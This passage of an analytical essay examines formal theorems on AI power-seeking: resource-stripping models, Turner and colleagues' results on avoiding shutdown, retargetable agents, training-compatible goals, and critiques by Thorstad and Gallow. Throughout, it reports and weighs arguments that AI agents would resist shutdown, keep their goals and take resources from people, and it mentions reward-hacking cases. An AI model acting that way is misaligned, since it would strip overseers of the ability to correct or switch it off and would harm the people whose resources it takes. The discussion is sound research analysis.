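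With a weight of 2, the agent scores 7 by leaving *h* as it is and at most 6 otherwise. But *h* is safe only because it already holds what the agent wants. Suppose *h* instead starts as 1, 0, 1, and the people there like it that way. Leaving it alone scores 4 from *h* and 1 from *a*, for a total of 5. The agent can do better by burning one bit of *a* for the energy to change the 0 in *h* to a 1, then burning another to change the last bit of *a*. That scores 6 from *h* and 1 from *a*, for a total of 7, but the people lose the 0 they wanted.

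Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version of this result. If the agent gives *h* any positive weight, *h* ends up with at most one 0, because if there were two, the agent could burn one to change the other. They conclude that whatever the agent's values are, it "does not leave region h alone". The case of 1, 1, 1 with a weight of 2 shows that this is slightly too strong. But they also argue that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. If so, people are unlikely to want exactly what the agent wants for them.

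An agent that remakes *h* in this way uses up its own region's bits to change people's region to suit its own preferences, so it isn't competing with them for resources. The resource-competition story leaves out this danger, and cheap energy would not reduce it.

### How much concern would be enough

Benson-Tilsen and Soares dispute the view that an AI would leave humanity alone because the universe contains so many other resources. They attribute this view to the physicist Frank Tipler and reply that an agent can take resources from the region where people live as well as from everywhere else. To show that it would leave people alone, one has to show that taking their resources would use up more resources than it yielded. They think this is unlikely, given how much energy the Earth's biosphere holds.

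Their reply assumes that the agent can still use more energy. Suppose the agent in the first example starts with three units of energy. It can turn all of region *a* into 1s without touching *h*, so it gains nothing by burning *h*, and Theorem 2 doesn't apply. If it gives *h* even a tiny positive weight, it will leave *h* alone. Abundance can therefore protect people from an agent only if the agent reaches a point where more energy is of no use to it.

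The forum post *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that, in the real world, keeping people alive while AI systems expanded their industry would probably take well under a billionth of the resources those systems could eventually reach, so an extremely small motive to spare people could be enough. One commenter objected that a billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, and compared the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples.

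The post's author replied that "slight" concern meant enough concern to give up that billionth. In Theorem 3, this is concern greater than the gain. The reply makes the post's argument consistent but doesn't show that an AI would care that much. The commenter's shopper fairly represents an agent whose utilities add up over regions, because such an agent doesn't set aside a share of its resources for each thing it values. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Resources for Chapter 5*, a page on their book's website, hold that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount. The theorems can't settle this disagreement, because the model takes the agent's concern as given.

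Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes the related objection that the weight on *h* comes from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, and that nothing in the theorems suggests they would make it low. If they made it high, the agent would move resources into people's region instead of out of it. This is a good answer to the stripping of *h*, but it doesn't address the case of 1, 0, 1, where the weight is high and people still lose what they wanted. Designers would have to make the agent value the right things about people's region, as well as value the region highly.

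### What the model leaves out

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model is simple. Its agent compares every possible strategy and picks the best, which they say more or less assumes omniscience. Real systems have to use shortcuts, and the model can't show when a limited system would start stripping regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are still confident that a sufficiently powerful system that roughly maximised utility would very likely strip the same regions if it could work out how. That seems plausible for an obvious source of energy, but it is a judgement about real systems that the proofs don't cover.

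They also admit that the division into regions is unrealistic, since the physical world has no such boundaries. Waste heat from an AI's factories in one region could harm people in the next, even if the AI took nothing from them. The separation can also make theft look safer than it is, because people in *h* who object to what the agent does there can't, in the model, damage anything it keeps elsewhere. The agent risks only the resources it sends to *h*. Tarsney points out that theorems with such specific rules about regions and resources give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

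The case for seizing resources also relies on the idea that having more of them can never hurt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the conditions under which this is true. Let Π₁ be the set of policies open to an agent and Π₂ a larger set that contains all of Π₁. The best policy in Π₂ is at least as good as the best in Π₁, provided the old policies keep their values and remain available without penalty. Getting resources in the real world takes time and may provoke a response, so the old policies may not keep their values. In the Bit Universe, nobody responds and only the final state counts, so the agent can take as long as it likes.

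*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post that accompanied *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, objects that the model makes the agent's utility depend on "resources", a big assumption that the later theorems drop. Strictly speaking, utility depends only on the states of regions, but the model does assume from the start that certain things count as resources and that they make further actions possible.

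The model is also limited because it places the agent outside the world it acts on. Nothing in the basic model can damage the agent or switch it off, so the theorems concern only resources and not self-protection, which was also on Omohundro's list of drives. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing death by a rule that the agent loses all its useful actions if certain regions enter certain states, but they call such devices "somewhat ad hoc".

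The model represents other agents only as part of the state of the region they occupy. It can include people or rival AI systems only if the agent can predict the results of its actions in their regions. The paper predicts that an agent will trade as long as trade brings in more than force, but the trading partner in the model returns a fixed result for each of the agent's actions, like a vending machine.

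Because the model treats people this way, it supports the indifference version of the popular story. All four premises of that version have counterparts in the model. The agent's lack of concern for people corresponds to indifference to *h*, or a small Δₕ. Its use for more resources corresponds to *v* > *u*, and a compatible cheap lunch in *h* puts people's resources within its reach. People cannot stop the agent, because the model assumes that it can carry out any strategy the rules allow and knows in advance what will happen.

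The theorems prove that if these conditions hold, the agent will take something from people's region. They don't show that it would take enough to kill anyone, although in the Bit Universe an indifferent agent burns everything.

The model doesn't support the rivalry version's premise that AI systems will come to see people as an opposing side, because no theorem requires the agent to want people harmed, or even to distinguish them from the rest of the region. It doesn't bear on the evolutionary version either, since it has a single agent and no population for selection to act on. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares was executive director, likewise warns that systems without any antisocial goals could have incentives to "manipulate, exploit, or compete with operators" merely because they were indifferent to the operators'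 goals. The popular story also uses the word "compete", but here it describes what the agent's actions do to people and implies no ill will.

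## Theorems about keeping options open

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built resources into their model. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which Turner and four colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, uses a model without them. The paper's theorems concern an agent that moves between situations, some of which are dead ends while others lead to many more. Under certain conditions, most goals give such an agent reason to avoid the dead ends.

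### States, rewards and patience

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Researchers usually describe the system's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. In Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze while ghosts give chase, a state is one arrangement of the player, pellets and ghosts, and an action is a move in some direction. The probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the player got there. Turner and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states and that the system always knows which one it is in.

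A reward function gives each state a number, and a policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, but later rewards count for less. A reward *k* steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. For example, a reward of 8 that is three steps away counts as 1 if γ = 0.5 and about 7.8 if γ = 0.99. Despite the name, a higher discount rate means a more patient agent. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy collects more discounted reward.

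### Power as an average

In this framework, power belongs to a state. To measure it, choose a reward function and work out the most that an agent starting in that state could collect. Then do the same for many other reward functions and take the average. A state has a lot of power if an agent there could do well whatever it turned out to want. Turner and colleagues write this as:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V(*s*, R, γ) − R(*s*) ]

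V(*s*, R, γ) is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect starting from state *s* under reward function R, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for the starting state, because the agent gets it no matter what it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If an agent's only possible move is into one dead end, where it stays forever, its present state has a power of 1/2, the average reward for a dead end. If it can choose between two dead ends, it will choose the better one, whose reward averages 2/3. With three dead ends the power is 3/4, and with *k* it is *k*/(*k* + 1). More options always mean more power in this example, but the gains shrink quickly. The second option adds about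 0.17, and the hundredth adds about 0.0001.

The formula assumes that the agent always finds the best policy, which can give odd results. For example, one possible policy is to pick the winning lottery ticket, so by this measure anyone in a shop that sells tickets has the power to win the lottery. An appendix to the paper therefore defines a version that uses the best policy the agent knows about. In its example, there are five dead ends, but reaching either of two of them requires finding one particular action among an astronomical number of others. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings has a power of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once it has found the three easy dead ends, and to 5/6 once it has found all five. An agent can thus gain this kind of power by learning, even if nothing else changes.

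### Counting goals by shuffling rewards

Claiming that most goals favour keeping options open requires a way to count goals, but there are infinitely many reward functions, and nobody knows how likely each one is. Turner and colleagues therefore take one reward function at a time, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each choice.

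Suppose an agent has to choose between two branches. One leads straight to A, which is shutdown. The other leads to a fork, where the agent can go on to B or C. All three are permanent, and the agent gets nothing at the fork itself. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes:

| Reward for A (shutdown) | Reward for B | Reward for C | Better branch for a very patient agent | Better branch when γ = 0.5 |
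|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shutdown | Shutdown |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shutdown | Shutdown |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Fork | Shutdown |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Fork | Shutdown |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Fork | Fork |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Fork | Fork |

A very patient agent would choose the fork under four of the six assignments and shutdown under the other two. This two-to-one ratio holds for any three different rewards. Whenever A has the highest reward, the agent chooses shutdown, but swapping A's reward with B's produces an assignment under which it chooses the fork, and swapping A's with C's produces another.

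The last column shows why patience matters. The agent reaches B or C one step later than it would reach A, so discounting multiplies their value by γ relative to A's. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 3 at B is worth 1.5, so the agent prefers a reward of 2 for shutting down. The agent now prefers shutdown in four of the six assignments.

"Most" has a weaker meaning in the theorems than in ordinary speech. Most reward functions favour one choice over another if, whichever reward function one starts with, at least as many of its shuffled versions strictly favour that choice as strictly favour the alternative. An even split would therefore count as "most". Turner and colleagues deal with this by adding conditions under which the reverse claim is false, so that the choice with more options has a real advantage.

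The count also gives every shuffled version equal weight. Four out of six would be the probability that a real system avoids shutdown only if its designers were equally likely to produce any of the six assignments. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and Thorstad objects that an agent's behavior with shuffled values is little evidence of how it will behave with its own.

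### The two main theorems

In one example, an agent starts in a corridor with three exits. One leads to shutdown. The other two lead to rooms that the agent can't leave, each with a top spot and a bottom spot. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay at either spot or move between them. The left-hand room is the same, except that the agent can't stay at the top spot.

In the right-hand room, the agent can do everything it can do in the left-hand room, and it can also stay at the top. Suppose the left-hand room gives a reward of 5 at the top and 1 at the bottom, while the right-hand room gives 2 and 1. A very patient agent cares about its average reward per step. It can average 3 on the left by moving between the top and bottom, and 2 on the right by staying at the top, so it goes left. If the rooms swap rewards, it can average 5 on the right and only 1.5 on the left, so it goes right.

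A swap of this kind turns every case where going left is better into one where going right is better, but some cases where going right is better stay that way. Suppose the right-hand room has rewards of 3 and 1 and the left-hand room has rewards of 2.5 and 0. Going right is better both before the swap, by 3 to 1.25, and after it, by 2.5 to 2. Going right is therefore better in at least as many cases as going left.

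The general result uses visit patterns, which record how often a policy takes the agent to each state, with later visits given less weight.

The **options theorem** compares two actions, *a* and *b*, that an agent can take. Suppose that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every visit pattern available after *b* into one available after *a*. Then, for most reward functions, *a* is at least as likely to be optimal as *b*, at any discount rate.

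The theorem also requires that the agent can't reach the states beyond *a* or *b* without first taking that action or an equivalent one. Otherwise, the choice might not commit the agent to anything. If the agent also can't return to its starting point after taking *b*, *a* tends to lead to states with at least as much power as *b* does.

The visit patterns have to match exactly, including their timing. The fork in the table doesn't meet this condition because the agent needs an extra step to reach B or C. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that such symmetries are hard to satisfy, and they prove another theorem for agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. That average depends only on the agent's long-run pattern, such as staying in one state for ever or going round a fixed cycle, so the steps taken to get there don't matter.

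**End-state theorem.** Let D and E be two sets of long-run patterns the agent can reach. If swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns E into part of D, then for most reward functions the agent is at least as likely to find its best long-run pattern in D as in E.

This theorem also requires that the states in D and E not appear in any other long-run pattern that could be best for some reward function. Otherwise, swapping rewards between D and E might also make a third possibility more attractive, and the count would no longer compare only D and E.

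The result about shutdown follows from the end-state theorem. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so an agent can end up elsewhere only by avoiding shutdown altogether. If there is at least one other state where the agent could stay forever, most reward functions make ending up elsewhere at least as good as ending up in shutdown. If there are at least two such states, it is false that most reward functions make shutdown at least as good as ending up elsewhere.

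Turner and colleagues apply this to a moment in Pac-Man when going left means running into a ghost. That leads to a "game over" screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run patterns. The player therefore does better under most reward functions by not going left, even though most of these functions have nothing to do with the game's usual score. For example, a reward function could give the player points for sitting in one corner of the maze, and the player would still have to stay alive to get there.

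The options theorem also applies to harmless behaviour, such as a robot avoiding a vase as it crosses a room. Breaking the vase would permanently rule out every future in which the vase is whole, so the theorem suggests that most reward functions favour leaving it intact for now. Avoiding the vase therefore counts as seeking power in the formal sense.

### When power is out of the way

Optimal policies don't always head for the states with the most power, although the paper's title suggests that they do. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019), which Turner posted under an online name, gives a counterexample suggested by a colleague. A student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school and then either enter a third career or go on to college. Trade school therefore keeps all three careers open, while college keeps only two.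 But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, one of the two college careers is best two-thirds of the time, and in those cases the student does better by going straight to college.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* analyzes a similar problem in which rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. The state with all three options has a power of 3/4 and the state with two has 2/3, but going to the more powerful state is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Extra options don't help an agent that has no use for them, and collecting them takes time.

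The post concludes that this rules out any theorem that agents always seek the future states with the most power or resources. What an agent should do depends on where it starts. The results hold best at forks where each action leads to its own set of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common wherever some actions are irreversible. Shutdown is a clear example, since an agent that shuts down can't go back and try something else.

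Even at such a fork, the end-state theorem is about where agents end up, not the route they take. A robot could stand still in the middle of a room forever, and most reward functions give it reason not to. That doesn't give it reason to avoid the middle, because it can leave at any time.

### Avoiding shutdown and taking resources

The proofs cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues go beyond these results in the paper's discussion section, where they suggest that an agent of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating it if it could. They also conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

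Of these two claims, the one about deactivation follows more directly from the proofs, since it applies the shutdown result fairly directly. If engineers are about to switch the agent off, and some action would prevent it, most reward functions favour that action or another with the same effect. But the theorem doesn't specify what preventing shutdown involves, and whether people lose anything depends on which actions are available in the environment. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, avoids one kind of shutdown by returning to its charger before the battery runs out.

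Proving the conjecture about resources would require describing an environment with other agents and a resource they all use, then showing that taking the resource from the others makes more long-run patterns possible than leaving it with them. The paper has no such result. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when or why power-seeking policies would disempower others. They cite earlier experiments in which researchers made a human player's control over the future part of an agent's goal. Agents that minimised this control behaved like adversaries, and agents that maximised it were helpful.

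The paper's theorems apply to optimal policies in finite, fully visible environments, whereas some information is hidden in most real tasks and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to carry over, but they say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents would seek power.

### Agents that don't maximise

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the counting argument beyond optimal policies. It argues that the counting works because one can redirect the agent by changing its goal, whether or not the agent pursues that goal perfectly. So developers mostly can't prevent shutdown avoidance by building systems that settle for less than the maximum.

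They consider any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and makes a choice. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if, for every setting that makes it favour A, there are *n* ways of shuffling the setting that make it favour B instead. The procedure must accept the shuffled settings, and no two shuffles may produce the same result, so that no setting is counted twice. The theorem is that at least *n* times as many settings then favour B as favour A. The 2021 paper had only conjectured that larger sets of options would produce larger majorities.

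Their example is a simplified Pac-Man who can run into a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which again gives six arrangements. A maximiser chooses a fruit in four of them. An agent that always picks the worst outcome also chooses a fruit in four, because one of the two fruits is worst in more arrangements than the ghost is. An agent that makes random mistakes but chooses better outcomes more often (researchers call this Boltzmann rationality) usually chooses a fruit in the same four arrangements as the maximiser.

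A satisficer picks at random among all the outcomes that are good enough. If "good enough" means a utility of at least 3, both the 10 and the 5 qualify. When the ghost has a utility of 0, which happens in two of the six arrangements, the satisficer always chooses a fruit. In the other four, the ghost and one fruit both qualify, and the satisficer is equally likely to choose either. It never favours the ghost, so the theorem holds, but its tendency to survive is much weaker than the maximiser's.

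Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for several other rules, and for any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. The options must also have the right symmetry, with B containing *n* copies of A. An agent that always chooses the ghost, whatever its setting, is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The result depends on what the rewards attach to. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game set in a temple full of traps, the player starts with five possible moves (up, down, left, right and jump). Suppose that every move except going down would kill the player. If rewards attach to the moves themselves, four times as many shuffled reward functions favour one of the other moves as favour going down. If rewards attach to what happens later in the game, most reward functions favour going down, because the player has to survive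 to reach most of the later outcomes. The same counting method gives opposite answers, so we need to know which kind of reward describes the agent before choosing between them.

Turner and Tadepalli think that rewards for outcomes are more useful in practice and more worrying. If a player's reward depends only on what is on the screen after 1,000 steps, most reward functions favour leaving the first room, because far more screens are possible outside it. A player who presses buttons at random will probably die in the first room, but one who picks a final screen at random and works out how to reach it will probably have to leave. Turner and Tadepalli compare this difference to that between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

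Real learning algorithms have to discover what is outside the first room before any reward there can influence them. DQN, a game-playing algorithm from 2015, never learns to leave that room, so changing the rewards cannot make it leave. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will find a sword in one of them, in addition to the key in the first room. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two rewards will make it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better algorithms tend to be more retargetable, and speculate that sufficiently advanced training would produce agents that seek power over people.

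That last step goes well beyond the game because it assumes that different rewards would give a trained system correspondingly different goals. Turner and Tadepalli also label this assumption speculation. Turner has also become less confident in the original result. In a 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he wrote that the post's narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it misrepresents the role of reward in training.

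### Goals that survive training

Counting over every possible reward function ignores the effect of training, which is supposed to rule out most bad goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether the argument still works when counting only the goals that training leaves open. They call this the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

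CoinRun, a simple video game, shows why this set can contain more than one goal. Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its behaviour was consistent with two goals, getting the coin and reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine a trained agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or do something else. If shutting down is the best choice under one of the agent's possible goals, they can construct a second goal by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could revisit many times if it kept running. The agent encountered neither state in training, so the second goal fits its training record just as well as the first. But under the second goal, staying on is better, because the agent can collect the high reward repeatedly instead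 of once.

If the agent could keep revisiting any of *n* states in this way, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* counterparts that favour avoiding it. At least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90 per cent.

The result depends on six assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training, which Krakovna and Kramar represent as a reward function.
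- The goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent is patient enough for repeat visits to be worth more than a single one.
- The agent can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

The patience the agent needs depends on the environment. If it can move straight to a state and stay there, any discount rate above zero is enough. If it can visit the state only once every ten steps, starting ten steps from now, the discount rate must be above about 0.93.

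The assumption that rewards are never negative matters more than it might seem to. In this model, shutdown gives its reward once and then nothing, whereas Turner and colleagues treat it as a state whose reward continues for ever. Without negative rewards, staying on can't reduce the reward an agent has already accumulated. If every further step carried a penalty, as in a maze where the player loses a point per second, ending the episode early could be the best choice under many goals.

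The last assumption is the most restrictive. The swapped goals all fit the agent's behaviour in training only because training contained no information about the states involved. If developers had trained the agent on shutdown in similar situations, some of those goals would no longer fit, and the count would change. Krakovna and Kramar call for research on relaxing their assumptions and on how likely those assumptions are to hold. They have proved that good behaviour in training doesn't by itself rule out shutdown avoidance in a situation unlike anything in training.

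### A world with one agent

Pac-Man's ghosts are the closest thing to a rival in any of these papers, but they are modeled as part of the environment. Like walls, they affect which state each move leads to. An engineer who could shut the agent down would be represented similarly in a Markov decision process, as some probability that the agent's next state is shutdown. The model would not include the engineer's goals or any options the engineer could lose.

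The central theorems also contain nothing scarce. The agent has no stock of energy that could run out, and visiting a state doesn't use it up. Tarsney criticises the theorems for assuming that the agent's goal is a discounted sum of rewards, but that assumption has no more to do with competition than their other assumptions do. The theorems therefore lack both the second party and the limited supply that the resource-competition story starts with.

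## What critics say the theorems leave unproved

The critics mostly accept the proofs, but they argue that an AI system could behave exactly as the theorems predict and never threaten anyone. Predicting a catastrophe requires further claims about the system's goals and how far it would go to achieve them, and the critics think nobody has established those claims.

### From a useful thing to a catastrophe

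Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis moves from what would be useful to many agents to what they are likely to do. Thorstad argues that the second doesn't follow from the first, and that even the second is too weak to support a prediction of disaster. He separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
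- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even though money would serve many of his goals. His example shows that Goal Realization doesn't guarantee Goal Pursuit, because an agent with several goals won't always sacrifice the rest for something that helps with one of them.

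Catastrophic Goal Pursuit differs from Goal Pursuit in degree. Most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people fear failure, but also because most don't find world domination appealing. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power doesn't necessarily wipe out its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

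These comparisons are only partly reassuring. In the resource-stripping model, an agent that cares about people's region still takes from it when the gain elsewhere is large enough. Scruples restrain an agent only if they outweigh what it would gain by dropping them, and a system far more capable than any bank robber might have much more to gain.

### Slightly wrong goals and disastrous ones

Some researchers try to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit by arguing that companies will deploy misaligned systems. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be trivial. For example, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. A prediction of catastrophe requires a system that either gives far too little weight to people losing power or values some other goal so highly that achieving it outweighs that loss. In the Bit Universe, the first case corresponds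 to a low weight on people's region, and the second to a huge gain in the other region.

The known examples of misalignment are much milder than the feared catastrophe. One agent, rewarded for leaving fewer tomatoes visibly dry, learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to open chests with keys, then in a new setting collected keys and ignored the chests. The frightening cases people cite are thought experiments. In Stuart Russell's, a machine that has to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which rejected it for the right moral reasons. He concludes that systems with such broad training are unlikely to take an instruction so literally.

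GPT-4o's answer shows that it could explain what was wrong with the plan. The answer is weaker evidence of what a system would do in the middle of a long task, when nobody asks it what is wrong. In a 2024 working paper, Thorstad himself separates moral understanding from moral motivation, and says that anyone who expects the motivation to be missing has to argue for it. That is fair, but anyone who expects it to be present needs an argument too.

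### What the shutdown result is for

Thorstad first objects that the theorem of Turner and colleagues supports the wrong premise, a fault he calls premise shifting. The shutdown result is a good reply to the claim that people could simply switch off an AI that tried to take over, because such an AI would probably resist. But this reply assumes that the AI is already trying to take over, so it can't also be the reason to expect that an AI would try.

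A defender could answer that an agent with a harmless goal might disempower people to stop them from switching it off. Thorstad agrees that this would close the gap in the argument if the agent had to disempower everyone to stay on, but the theorem doesn't show that it would have to. An agent could also stay on by doing its job so well that nobody wanted to replace it.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would gather resources at others' expense, which comes closer to what the argument requires. Thorstad tests the idea against the philosopher Adam Bales's three ways of losing power: AI systems might hold illegitimate power over people, or people might lose the ability to build flourishing lives or their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The theorems don't establish any of the three, because whether power in the formal sense hurts anyone depends on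 the agent's goals.

### Dreamland

Thorstad also argues that a danger poses little existential risk if engineers could easily remove it. He uses an example called Dreamland to test whether the theorem establishes "threat durability", meaning that the danger would be hard to remove.

In the earlier example, an agent chooses between shutdown and a fork leading to B or C. If it is very patient, it avoids shutdown under two-thirds of the ways of assigning three different rewards. This result can reverse if shutdown is replaced with Dreamland, a virtual world that the agent can never leave and where it can only do harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has four states and the agent can stay in any of them forever, there are six possible final states and 720 ways to distribute six different rewards among them. The highest reward is in Dreamland in 480 of these and at B or C in the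 other 240, so the agent chooses the harmless branch under two-thirds of the assignments. With eighteen harmless states, it would do so under nine-tenths.

Although nothing about B or C has changed, the end-state theorem leads to the same conclusion, because swapping B with one Dreamland state and C with another turns the fork's outcomes into some of Dreamland's.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad choices. If they accept the result, engineers can remove the threat by telling AI systems about Dreamland. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them alike. But then they are no longer counting states, and the case for shutdown avoidance depended on counting shutdown as a single state.

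Defenders could reject the result and still rely on counting, but they would have to count something else. If the agent doesn't care which sheep it is counting, the four Dreamland states are one outcome, and the two-to-one majority for the fork returns. This count depends on a judgement about which differences matter to the agent. Turner and Tadepalli's example of *Montezuma's Revenge* already showed that such a judgement can reverse the answer, since counting moves and counting outcomes gave opposite results. A defender who makes judgements about what a real agent cares about has little basis for refusing to discuss whether it would care about people.

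A defender could also accept the arithmetic but deny that engineers could use it. The theorem favours Dreamland only if Dreamland offers more distinct outcomes than the world outside. Engineers would have to build it on a computer somewhere in that world, and an agent that stayed outside could count sheep on a similar computer or do many other things. On that description, the outside world contains a copy of Dreamland, and the theorem favours staying out. This seems a good answer to the proposed fix, although the defender would still have to justify the description.

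### Values the agent doesn't have

Thorstad's remaining objection is that shuffled rewards are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on its own values, and whether it would have avoided shutdown with different values doesn't affect what it does. A defender might reply that the count measures how much luck is involved when an agent doesn't avoid shutdown. If most rearrangements of its values would make it avoid shutdown, a slightly different design or training environment could easily have produced an agent that did.

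Thorstad answers with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would think robbing her mildly good and helping her terrible, but Thorstad doesn't think he could easily have become that person. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, most ways of rearranging the values among the four options favour a crime, but that doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

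This objection is convincing against a count over every possible reward function. Krakovna and Kramar partly avoid it because they count only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training, but they still assume that the agent's goal is drawn at random from those. Training doesn't cover every situation, but neither did Thorstad's upbringing, and he doesn't decide at random whether to rob someone on an unfamiliar street. It is an open question whether training shapes an AI system's values as reliably as a decent upbringing shapes a person's. Thorstad thinks that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect training data to conclude that switching itself off was better than disempowering humanity. He doesn't prove this, and the model of Turner and colleagues can't be used to test it because it doesn't represent learning.

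### If an AI's desires were a lottery

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow (2024) grants the assumption Thorstad disputes, that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random. He imagines such an agent, Sia, and assigns each way the world could turn out a random number for how much she likes it. Each number is drawn with the same average and is as likely to fall above it as below it. The draws are independent, so knowing how much Sia likes one outcome doesn't help predict how much she likes another. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

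In a one-off choice between two options, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is dancing. When there are more options or a series of choices, Gallow finds that Sia has some tendencies that don't depend on what she wants.

Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose one option has a certain result and two others each lead to one of two results on the toss of a coin. If the value Sia places on each result is drawn at random from a bell curve, the certain option is best for her about 37 per cent of the time, compared with about 32 per cent for each of the others. An uncertain option is worth the average of its two results, and an average of two random numbers tends to be closer to the middle than a single number, so it is less often the best of the three. Gallow doesn't think this favours conquest, because new technology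 tends to make the future harder to predict and the result of an attempt to eliminate humanity might depend on how people fought back.

Sia also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between A and B, or change them in a way that will make her choose A. Keeping them leads to two of the three possible results, so it is better two times out of three if each result is equally likely to be her favorite. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the broader claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to serve that goal, because the agent no longer has it.

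Finally, Sia favours choices that give her more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, she waits nine times out of ten, because today's prize has only a one in ten chance of being her favourite. Turner and colleagues have a similar result about keeping options open.

This last tendency would not necessarily make Sia get rid of people, even though they could switch her off. Gallow points out that other thinking beings force an agent to make decisions, so a future without them might offer fewer choices. A bias towards having more choices also differs from a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with one chance in six of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Most of the possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so if she settles on a plan at the start, she will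 probably play.

Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis has some truth but is mostly false. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If someone is asked to name a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

Another of Gallow's results gives defenders some support. In a one-off decision with *n* options, no two of which can lead to the same outcome, the probability that Sia chooses any given option is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. If there are three options and one would disempower humanity, a random goal would favour that one at least 25 per cent of the time. But with ten options the minimum is about 0.2 per cent, so the figure depends on how one divides up the options, which is much the same difficulty as in Dreamland.

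The model's weakest assumption is probably that Sia's desires about different outcomes are independent of each other. An agent that wants paperclips likes a world with a million of them and likes a world with a million and one slightly more, whereas Sia might love the first and hate the second. Her desires are therefore very unlike any goal a company would try to build, and this may make more resources of little use to her. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter argued that most agents with random desires would value control over the future, so they would gather power early and use it later. Gallow replied that he was not at all confident about what Sia would do in the commenter's example. He also agreed that the place to object was his probability distribution over desires, and he asked anyone who rejected it to say which other distribution made power-seeking likely.

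### Having a fortune and chasing one

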